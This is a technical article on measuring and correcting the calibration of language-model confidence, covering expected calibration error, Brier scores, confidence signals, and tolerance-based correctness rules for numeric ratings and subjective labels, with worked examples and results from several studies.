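# Calibration of language models on subjective labels and numeric tolerances

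## How calibration is measured when answers are right or wrong

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. When a calibrated weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. The same test applies to a language model, which can give each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Users want this number to decide which answers to check. Most methods for measuring its quality were developed on quiz questions, exam questions and image labels, where an answer is either right or wrong.

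Many tasks now given to language models don't have answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the politeness of a sentence from 0 to 100. Human raters average 62 and the model answers 58. Exact match counts the model's answer as wrong, which makes little sense when the ratings are so close. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, count any rating within a tolerance, such as 10 points, as correct and compute calibration error on that basis (T-ECE). Or suppose that 70 of 100 annotators label an online comment hateful. A dataset that keeps only the majority label records the comment as hateful. A model that answers "hateful" with confidence 0.7 then looks underconfident, although 0.7 is the share of annotators who agree with it.

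For both subjective labels and numeric tolerances, the problem starts with the correctness rule, which turns an answer and a reference into a score. Every later step in measuring calibration takes a score of zero or one as input. This section describes the binary method first because the adaptations to ratings and disputed labels each change some part of it.

### Expected calibration error

Write *c* for the confidence in an answer and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

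$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite dataset can confirm this at every *p*, since few answers share exactly the same confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the problem with bins. Sort the *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

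Ten answers are enough to see it work:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The model is overconfident in the top two rows and underconfident in the bottom one, and the absolute value stops these errors from cancelling. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence, defined as mean confidence minus accuracy, to show the direction of the error. Here it is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. For ECE, the averaging inside each bin has to come before the subtraction, because averaging |*y* − *c*| over individual answers measures something different and would give 0.42.

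Papers differ in how they draw the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used 10 with equal numbers of predictions in each, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh bin for answers with confidence of exactly 1. These choices change the result, as *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out, so a difference of a point or two between ECE figures from separate papers probably means very little. One remedy that paper describes, smooth ECE, replaces the bins with a kernel average whose width comes from the data.

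A worse defect is that a model can have an ECE of zero while giving its user no way to tell good answers from bad ones. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. A model that attaches confidence *b* to every answer puts them all in a single bin, where mean confidence and accuracy both equal *b*, so its ECE is zero. In the example, a program that always printed 0.6 would have a lower ECE than the model in the table.

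### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Its great merit is that it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is correct with probability *p* but reports *c*. The expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$
$$= p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The forecaster's report does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term, (*c* − *p*)², is zero only when *c* = *p*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Squared error is strictly proper because every other report has a worse expected score. Absolute error is not proper, because its expected value is linear in *c*, so a forecaster who believed 0.7 would do best to report 1.

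*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The simulation drew 100,000 questions of random difficulty and ten answers to each, with half of all answers correct on average. An estimator that always gave 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. Another estimator, which used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer, had almost the same ECE (0.01) but a better Brier score (0.17).

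The reason is visible once the score comes apart into its pieces. Group the answers by confidence, so that group *k* has *n*ₖ answers, confidence *c*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; b(1-b).$$

Reliability is a squared cousin of ECE. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread out around the base rate, and a larger spread lowers the score. The last term depends only on how often the model is right. (The identity is exact when all answers in a group share one confidence; with wide bins it is approximate. Some papers, among them *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), speak of calibration and refinement instead, where refinement is the last term minus resolution.)

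For the ten answers above, the sum is 0.021 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.246. Always stating the base rate makes reliability and resolution zero, which leaves a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), here 0.240. The model in the table therefore scores slightly worse than that constant forecast, even though its confidence carries information. If its confidences matched the observed accuracies of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.225.

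A model that always states 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its base rate of right answers. This makes 0.25 a convenient chance level, but often an easy one to beat. A model that is right 95% of the time could score 0.0475 by stating 0.95 for every answer, so a Brier score of 0.10 would be poor for that model but excellent for one that is right half the time. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

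Many papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it does not measure calibration, just as ECE does not measure resolution.

### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers get a confidence out of a language model in four usual ways.

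**Verbalized confidence** is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. It asks for an integer from 0 to 100 and explains that 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 means total certainty. The experimenter divides the number by 100 to get a probability. The request can accompany the question or follow the answer, and some versions ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. This method requires access only to the model's text, which is all that outsiders can see of many commercial systems.

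**Agreement among samples** can serve as a measure of confidence. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and the confidence is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If seven of ten runs name Canberra as Australia's capital and three name Sydney, the answer is Canberra with a confidence of 0.7. Lettered options are easy to count, but counting free-text answers requires deciding whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used another language model to decide this.

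**Token probability** uses numbers the model computes anyway. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter takes the probabilities of the option letters, rescales them to sum to 1 and keeps the largest. Longer answers need some kind of average over their tokens. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compare the ordinary mean with the geometric mean,

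$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{L} P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{everything before it})\Bigr)^{1/L},$$

where *L* is the number of tokens. They also compare averaging over the final answer alone with averaging over the whole response, reasoning included. The choice matters because a final number can be nearly certain given a chain of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

**P(True)**, from Kadavath and colleagues, puts a further question to the model. A new prompt repeats the original question, shows the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is true or false. The confidence is

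$$c = \frac{P(\text{“True”})}{P(\text{“True”}) + P(\text{“False”})}.$$

Showing the model several of its own alternative answers first improved the judgment, mostly on short-answer tasks.

Verbalized confidence and P(True) both involve prompting the model to judge whether an answer is correct. Agreement among sampled answers and token probability instead measure how likely the model is to produce a given answer. That likelihood can be a proxy for correctness when a question has one right answer and few ways to word it.

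### Correcting the confidence afterwards

A developer with a stock of answers whose outcomes are known can leave the model alone and fit a function that maps its raw confidence to a better one. This is post-hoc calibration. Let *z* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) be the log-odds of the raw confidence and σ the logistic function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The three common methods are

$$\text{temperature scaling:}\quad \hat c = \sigma(z/T),\quad T>0$$
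$$\text{Platt scaling:}\quad \hat c = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$
$$\text{isotonic regression:}\quad \hat c = f(c),\ \ f \text{ non-decreasing, chosen to minimize } \sum_i (f(c_i)-y_i)^2.$$

With several answer options, temperature scaling divides every option's raw score (its logit) by *T* before converting the scores to probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function. On the ten answers above, it would return 0.5 for both of the bottom two groups and 0.75 for the top group.

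*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that, for a single confidence, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with β = 0. Without β, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.9 into 0.71, but no temperature can push 0.9 below 0.5. If answers at 0.9 are right only 30% of the time, Platt scaling can lower the confidence to 0.3, but temperature scaling cannot. (With *K* options the floor is 1/*K*.) The objective used to fit *T* also matters. Guo and colleagues minimized the negative log-likelihood, which is a proper score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) instead chooses *T* between 0.1 and 100 to minimize ECE. That seems risky, because when half the answers are correct, a huge *T* can bring ECE close to zero by flattening every confidence to about 0.5.

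Temperature scaling of a single confidence keeps answers in the same order, and so does Platt scaling when the slope α is positive. The slope is usually positive, but Ma and colleagues fitted a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct's P(True) on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. This reversed the ranking, though the ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032.

### How well the signals do on questions with one right answer

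The modern literature starts from Guo and colleagues' finding that accurate neural networks had become badly overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Five years later, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the options were shown with letters. Calibration looked much worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to give answers people prefer, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it. Tian and colleagues then found that such chatbots were often better calibrated when asked to state their confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 when confidence was measured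 by agreement among ten samples.

That advantage has not held up everywhere. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, and found token probability the best calibrated, agreement next and stated numbers the worst. When they removed the answer options, token probability lost its lead: its ECE was 0.537, slightly worse than the 0.490 they got by converting the models' hedging phrases into probabilities. Tian and colleagues had tested mostly large commercial chatbots on free-text questions, without access to token probabilities, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Xia and colleagues' averages over 11 models show how much the dataset matters, even when every question calls for a short factual answer:

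| Signal | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Token probability after Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Stated confidence remains too high on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on law-school logic problems, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science trivia, because their confidence varied less than their accuracy. Newer models are also overconfident. On the multilingual factual questions of *MSQA* (2026), GPT-5.2-high had an ECE of 0.34 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 0.39, and for most models accuracy stayed between 20% and 50% even when they stated confidence above 90%. This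 is partly because models use so little of the confidence scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Further training of one of them with a Brier penalty lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability, but still helped to predict when a model would decline to answer.

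Post-hoc calibration corrects much of this miscalibration when labelled examples from the same task are available. In tests by Ma and colleagues, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the answer's token probability from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard, a difficult set of maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B got right 35% of the time. Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. But applying the correction learned on GSMHard to the easier GSM8K problems, which the same model got right 82% of the time, raised the ECE by 0.189.

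## What it means to be correct within a tolerance

All the scores so far start from a list of ones and zeros. A tolerance is the simplest way to get such a list when the answers are numbers. Let *ŷ* be the model's answer and *y* the reference, for example the average rating from a group of annotators. Wang and colleagues count the answer as correct if

$$|\hat y - y| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the researcher chooses ε > 0 to suit the purpose. T-ECE is ECE with this rule supplying the outcomes, so the accuracy of a confidence bin is the share of its answers that lie within ε of their references. Perfect calibration and the Brier score need the same substitution and no other. This is convenient, since all the existing software still runs. But the results now depend on two things that a quiz question doesn't have: a cutoff that somebody had to choose, and a reference that is often only an estimate.

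### Absolute, relative and order-of-magnitude tolerances

The rule above is an absolute tolerance, which allows the same error everywhere on the scale. This suits ratings with fixed endpoints and some counts. For example, *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biology data, has a question whose answer is 1,374,915 cells and counts any response within 50 cells of that number as correct.

A relative tolerance allows an error in proportion to the true value, |*ŷ* − *y*| ≤ *r*|*y*|. Its best-known use is in chart question answering, where a model reads a number from a chart. *PlotQA* (2019) accepted decimal answers within 5% of the correct value because exact match seemed too strict. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) used the same margin in a measure now known as relaxed accuracy, and *ChartAgent* (2025) lists seven later papers that also use it.

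An order-of-magnitude tolerance suits Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, count an answer as correct if

$$|\log_{10}\hat y - \log_{10} y| \le 0.5,$$

which allows a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Even so, their 15 open models, of 3 to 72 billion parameters, were right on only 12–34% of 529 such problems. The three rules accept very different ranges:

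| True value | Within 10 | Within 5% | Within half an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 to 50 | 38 to 42 | 13 to 126 |
| 4,000 | 3,990 to 4,010 | 3,800 to 4,200 | 1,265 to 12,649 |

Relative tolerances work poorly when zero on the scale is arbitrary, as it is for calendar years. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 passes as an answer when the correct year is 2008. Its own rule allows no error on values printed in the chart and 5% on values the reader must estimate. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% margin but requires an exact match for years. Relative tolerances also work poorly when the true value is near zero, because the allowed error shrinks toward zero. Relaxed accuracy in *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) divides by |*y*| or 10⁻⁸, whichever is larger. This avoids division by zero, but an answer of 0.001 still fails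 if the true value is 0. A hybrid rule that uses the larger of an absolute and a relative tolerance would accept that answer if the absolute tolerance were at least 0.001.

The order-of-magnitude rule is an absolute tolerance on the logarithm of the answer, and a 5% relative tolerance is very nearly one too (about ±0.02 in log₁₀). The discussion below uses absolute tolerances, but the arguments also apply to these two rules when errors are measured on a log scale.

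### Confidence depends on ε

Suppose a model's rating errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 15. With Φ the standard normal distribution function, the chance that an answer is correct is

$$P(|\hat y - y| \le \varepsilon) = 2\Phi(\varepsilon/15) - 1,$$

which is 26% at ε = 5, 50% at ε = 10 and 82% at ε = 20. If the model attaches a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, its T-ECE is 0.54, 0.30 or 0.02 depending on which of these the researcher picked. The answers and the confidence are the same in all three cases. A T-ECE without its ε is therefore close to meaningless, and so is a comparison of Brier scores across tolerances: a constant forecast of the base rate would score 0.19, 0.25 and 0.15.

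The model also needs to be given ε. Wang and colleagues include its value in the prompt, which asks for the probability that the prediction is within ±ε points of the true value. A bare "How confident are you?" doesn't specify how close the prediction must be to count as correct. Token probability doesn't account for ε either, because the probability of writing the digits "58" is the same whatever tolerance the researcher chooses.

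This dependence gives a consistency test that needs no reference answers at all. Any answer within 5 points of the truth is also within 10 points of it, so for a fixed answer and any ε₁ < ε₂,

$$P(|\hat y - y| \le \varepsilon_1) \le P(|\hat y - y| \le \varepsilon_2).$$

One way to test a model's confidence is to ask for it at several tolerances and check that it rises as the tolerance widens. If a model gives 80% at ε = 10 and 75% at ε = 20, the two confidences cannot both be right. If it gives 80% at 5, 10 and 20 points, its confidence never falls, but all three numbers could be right only if errors between 5 and 20 points never happened. The test still works when the model can change its answer with ε, because its old answer would be at least as likely to be correct under the wider tolerance.

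A model can pass this test and still be poorly calibrated. Confidences of 85%, 90% and 95% at tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 points rise as they should, but they would be far too high for the model above. A tester who assumes normal errors can apply a stricter test, because 50% at ε = 10 implies a standard deviation of about 15, and therefore roughly 82% at ε = 20.

### The best answer depends on the rule

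Under a tolerance, the expected score of an answer *x* is the probability that the truth lies between *x* − ε and *x* + ε. The best answer is therefore the centre of the window of width 2ε that holds the most probability. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives this result, along with the more familiar ones that the median is best for absolute error and the mean for squared error. If the model's belief is symmetric with a single peak, the same answer is best under all three scores. Ratings of offensiveness or hate are often lopsided, though, with most comments near the bottom of the scale.

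Suppose a model assigns equal probability to ten ratings for a comment: 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 22, 30, 45, 65 and 97. With ε = 10, the densest window runs from 2 to 22 and contains six of the ten.

| Answer | Chance of being within 10 | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (centre of densest window) | 60% | 22.8 | 34.3 |
| 19.5 (median) | 30% | 21.8 | 31.0 |
| 30 (mean) | 20% | 23.4 | 29.2 |

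Each answer scores best under its own rule, and a model that reports its mean achieves only a third of the accuracy it could attain under the tolerance. The best answer also depends on ε. At ε = 5 it lies between 6 and 7, and at ε = 30 all answers from 15 to 32 are equally good.

The Brier score can improve when a model chooses an answer that is less likely to be within tolerance. A calibrated model that answers 12 with confidence 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one that answers 30 with confidence 0.2 has a better (lower) expected score of 0.16. The score is proper for the confidence, but it doesn't reward a good choice of answer, so accuracy at the same ε has to be reported with it.

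Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters the scoring rule in advance or to ask for a named quantity, such as the mean. His simulation of a volatile asset price shows why. A forecaster who knew the true mean each day had an average absolute error of 0.97, slightly more than the 0.96 of one who answered 0.05 every day. Wang and colleagues disclose their rule in the prompt, which asks for the rating that is the "optimal center" of a ±ε interval. However, their resampling method is slightly off. It finds the densest window among repeated answers and uses the share of answers inside it as the confidence, but it reports the mean of those answers instead of the window's midpoint. On the ten ratings above, that would give an answer of 10.5 with confidence 0.6, although only five of the ten lie within 10 points of 10.5.

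Ordinary decoding doesn't optimize for any of these targets. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that choosing the most probable output is the right strategy only for exact match. In their example, a model gives a product review one star with probability 0.3, three stars with 0.3 and five stars with 0.4. The most probable answer is five and the median is three. If one star of error were allowed, the best answer would be four, which has a 70% chance of being correct because it covers both three and five, even though the model gives four stars zero probability.

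Lukasik and colleagues sampled 16 answers from PaLM-2 models and took the mean or median, depending on the metric. On sentence similarity, scored from 0 to 5, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. The gains were small, and the largest model barely improved on star ratings. The example suggests the gap could be wider under a tolerance rule, which they did not test.

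### Noise in the reference

The average of a few ratings is an estimate of what the whole population of raters would say. If individual ratings have standard deviation *s* and the dataset averages *n* of them, the reference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. A model that predicted the population mean perfectly would then be correct with probability

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{s}\right) - 1.$$

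With *s* = 20 and *n* = 5, the standard error is 8.9, so this perfect model is within 10 points of the reference only about 74% of the time. Raising that ceiling to 95% would take 16 raters per item. The formula assumes independent raters and normal noise. A model can beat the ceiling only by predicting the quirks of those five raters, so a score well above it would suggest that the labels had leaked into the training data.

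The noise also affects calibration. If a model's errors relative to the population mean have a standard deviation of 12, adding reference noise of 8.9 gives √(12² + 8.9²) ≈ 15, the figure used earlier. At ε = 10, the model is within tolerance of the population mean 60% of the time but of the recorded rating only 50% of the time. A confidence of 0.6 is therefore calibrated for the population mean but overconfident for the recorded rating. Asking for the chance of being close to "the true value" leaves it unclear which of the two is meant.

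A tolerance much smaller than the noise can make a test useless. *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations* (2026) gives the probability of rejecting a correct result as 2[1 − Φ(τ/σ)], where τ is the tolerance and σ the measurement noise, and compares tolerances of 5σ and of 5% of the signal. When the signal is no larger than σ, no tolerance works well. The formula implies that the 5% rule then rejects at least 96% of correct results, while the 5σ rule rejects almost none but accepts more than 99% of results with the wrong sign.

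Rounding in an answer key can do similar damage. One set of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, records only the power of ten of each answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič read the key as dropping the leading digits, so a true value of 5,000 becomes 1,000, and a model that answers 5,000 is off by 0.7 orders of magnitude and fails. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which uses the same questions to test confidence intervals, describes each key as the power of ten that best approximates the solution. Under that convention, 5,000 would become 10,000 and the correct answer would pass. Outright mistakes in the key matter less for now, because Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of the items in their main set as possible errors, far too few to explain accuracies of 12–34%.

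### Choosing ε

Reference noise sets a lower limit on a sensible ε, and the performance of a trivial answer sets an upper one. Suppose the recorded ratings in a dataset are normally distributed around 50 with standard deviation 25, each the average of five raters as before. A program that always answers 50 gives a baseline:

| ε | Always answering 50 | Model with error of 15 | Perfect prediction of the population mean |
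|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 26% | 42% |
| 10 | 31% | 50% | 74% |
| 20 | 58% | 82% | 97% |

A tolerance between 10 and 20 separates good predictors from bad ones most clearly here. At ε = 5 even a perfect predictor scores poorly, and at ε = 20 a program that ignores the text is right more than half the time. This calculation requires the individual ratings, but many datasets include only averages.

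Published tolerances have different justifications. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) measured how well humans read charts without printed values, found errors consistently within 2%, and set its tolerance at that level. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment* (2026) allows a difference of one score point because human raters vary by about that much. *SpatialBench* bases its margins on how much results vary across reasonable analysis choices. These are all better justifications than the 5% convention has, since it persists mostly because it makes benchmarks comparable.

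The most defensible basis for choosing a tolerance is probably how much an error would affect whoever uses the number. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) gives an example from medical meta-analysis. Two groups have means of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5, so the standardized difference between them is 0.40. If a model misreads both means by 5% in opposite directions, the calculated difference can be as low as −0.02 or as high as 0.82, even though both readings count as correct under a 5% tolerance. Keeping the difference within 0.1 of the true figure would require a tolerance of about 1.2%.

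A hard cutoff ignores how far an answer falls outside the tolerance, whatever the value of ε. With ε = 10, an error of 10 points counts as correct, while errors of 11 and 90 points both count as wrong. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) contrasts this jump with squared and absolute error, which change smoothly as the error grows. The cutoff loses a lot of information on Fermi problems, where 30–63% of Fortuna and Bertalanič's single-model answers were off by more than a factor of 100 and are treated the same as an answer off by a factor of four. The paper that introduced those problems, *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), instead subtracts a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error. Round numbers make the jump worse. If models and annotators both favour multiples of 5, changing "at most 10" to "less than 10" excludes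 two of the five error values that pass, −10 and 10.

Several studies of accuracy do vary ε. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen recent models to read values off figures in biology preprints. Tightening the tolerance from 5% to 2% lowered every model's accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points but barely changed the ranking. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 87.5% to 73.8%. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), 92% of 96 pass-or-fail verdicts stayed the same when ε doubled and 88% when it halved.

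Carstensen's rankings were less stable. On charts from *PlotQA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 points below DePlot at a tolerance of 1% and 4 points above it at 10%. DePlot is an older model built only to turn charts into tables. Carstensen acknowledges choosing the headline tolerance of 5% after seeing results.

*ChartAgent* reports accuracy at six tolerances from 0.1% to 15%. Its own system leads at all of them, but its lead over GPT-4o is 1 point at 0.1% and 17 points at 5%. In the same table, DePlot's accuracy falls from 41.4% to 40.3% as the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%. Accuracy on the same set of answers cannot fall as the tolerance widens, so the table must contain an error or mix different runs. The consistency test for confidence uses the same inequality.

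Wang and colleagues, who measure calibration, give only an example value of ε, 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and report no results at a second value. Researchers can recompute accuracy at any tolerance from stored answers, but a stated confidence refers to the ε in the prompt, so measuring calibration at a new tolerance requires asking the model again.

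## How confidence signals perform on tolerance tasks

Researchers developed the four common confidence signals for questions with one right answer, so each signal needs some change before it can represent confidence that an answer is within ε of the reference.

### Adapting the four signals

**Verbalized confidence** requires only that the prompt state the value of ε, as Wang and colleagues' prompt does, and that the model take it into account. The age-at-death study below found that some models hardly take it into account.

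On tolerance tasks, agreement among samples is the largest share of answers that fit in a window of width 2ε, where ε is the tolerance. Suppose ten runs give 40, 52, 55, 58, 60, 60, 63, 65, 75 and 80. With ε = 10, a window from 50 to 70 holds seven of them, the most possible, so the confidence is 0.7. Counting only identical answers would give 0.2.

When confidence is the largest share of a model's sampled answers that fit within a 20-point window, it measures the spread of those answers, which may have little to do with their error. A model that takes sarcastic praise at face value might rate a comment's politeness at 80, 81 and 82 in three runs and get a confidence of 1, even if annotators gave it 20. Small samples also inflate the confidence, because the window is placed where the most answers fall. If a model picked ratings at random from a 100-point scale, any 20-point window would hold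 about a fifth of them in the long run. But among five such ratings, at least two lie within 20 points of each other more than 99.9% of the time, so the confidence would almost never be below 0.4.

**Token probability** is the chance of writing exactly those digits, whatever the tolerance. Suppose a model answers 60 and its probabilities for all possible ratings are:

| Rating | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
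|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The probability of "60" alone is 0.20. To get a confidence that refers to the tolerance, add up the probabilities of all the integers within ε of the answer *ŷ*:

$$c_\varepsilon = \sum_{k=\hat y-\varepsilon}^{\hat y+\varepsilon} P(k).$$

This gives 0.50 at ε = 5, 0.72 at ε = 10 and 0.95 at ε = 20. The sum can never fall as ε grows, so it always passes the consistency test. With enough samples from the same prompt, the share of resampled answers in a window approaches the sum over that window. If the model reasons before answering, resampling also varies the reasoning, which one set of token probabilities does not. The sum has the same weakness as resampling because it measures the spread of the model's answers rather than their error.

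Summing the probabilities within a tolerance window is easy if the model's vocabulary has a single token for each integer. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, converts the raw scores of the tokens 0 to 100 into probabilities that sum to 1. The same step works for ratings. But many models write "58" as a "5" followed by an "8", and getting the full distribution then requires running the model once for each possible first digit. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, avoided this by treating the two digits as independent when averaging over confidence percentages. That is a reasonable shortcut for an average, which depends mostly on the first digit, but it can make the sum over a window badly wrong. If a model is equally likely to write 59 and 61,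 and writes 59, the shortcut moves the other half of the probability from 61 to 69. A tolerance of 5 around 59 would then capture half the probability instead of all of it.

Wang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rating's tokens instead of summing over neighbouring numbers. For a two-token number, this is the square root of the number's probability, so the 0.20 in the example becomes 0.45. The same answer could get a confidence of 0.20, 0.45 or 0.72, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens and whether the experimenter adds the probabilities of neighbouring numbers. Decimals make this inconsistency worse. *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) recommends using only the digits before the decimal point, because the later digits have more candidate tokens and so look uncertain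 even when the prediction is good.

**P(True)** works as before, except that the prompt should state the tolerance, because "Is a politeness rating of 58 correct?" has no definite answer.

### Fourteen constructs and eight models

Wang and colleagues compared all four signals on 14 constructs, their word for qualities a social scientist might want to measure in a text. The constructs, which come from nine datasets with human labels, are formality, politeness, offensiveness, hate speech, argument quality, the funniness of edited headlines, the monetary policy stance of central bank sentences, three dimensions of emotion (valence, arousal and dominance), and how typical a text is of the mystery genre, the romance genre, the Democratic Party or the Republican Party. Each dataset supplied 291 to 1,000 texts, with labels rescaled to 0–100.

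The prompt asks for integer ratings that use the full range, without rounding to fives or tens, and includes the confidence question as one more item to rate. It also tells the model to judge each item independently. That instruction fits badly with the confidence question, which is about the accuracy of another item, and may have made verbalized confidence perform worse than it otherwise would have.

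The table gives T-ECE followed by the Brier score, averaged over constructs. Correlation is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings in the runs with verbalized confidence. The figures in brackets come from the runs with token probability. Resampling takes a lot of compute, so its column covers only 100-text subsets of four datasets.

| Model | Correlation | Verbalized | Resampling | Token probability | P(True) |
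|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.501 | 0.342 / 0.351 | 0.568 / 0.558 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.605 | 0.466 / 0.440 | 0.654 / 0.648 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.537 | 0.396 / 0.400 | 0.431 / 0.413 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.587 | 0.516 / 0.495 | 0.604 / 0.588 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 (0.427) | 0.459 / 0.441 | 0.426 / 0.414 | 0.180 / 0.262 | 0.597 / 0.580 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.485 (0.254) | 0.540 / 0.508 | 0.455 / 0.383 | 0.228 / 0.261 | 0.357 / 0.321 |
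| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.287 (0.262) | 0.425 / 0.412 | 0.538 / 0.479 | 0.207 / 0.229 | 0.693 / 0.665 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 (0.425) | 0.478 / 0.453 | 0.565 / 0.543 | 0.212 / 0.258 | 0.513 / 0.482 |

These are bad results. Only one entry in the table beats the chance-level Brier score of 0.25, DeepSeek-R1-7B's token probability at 0.229.

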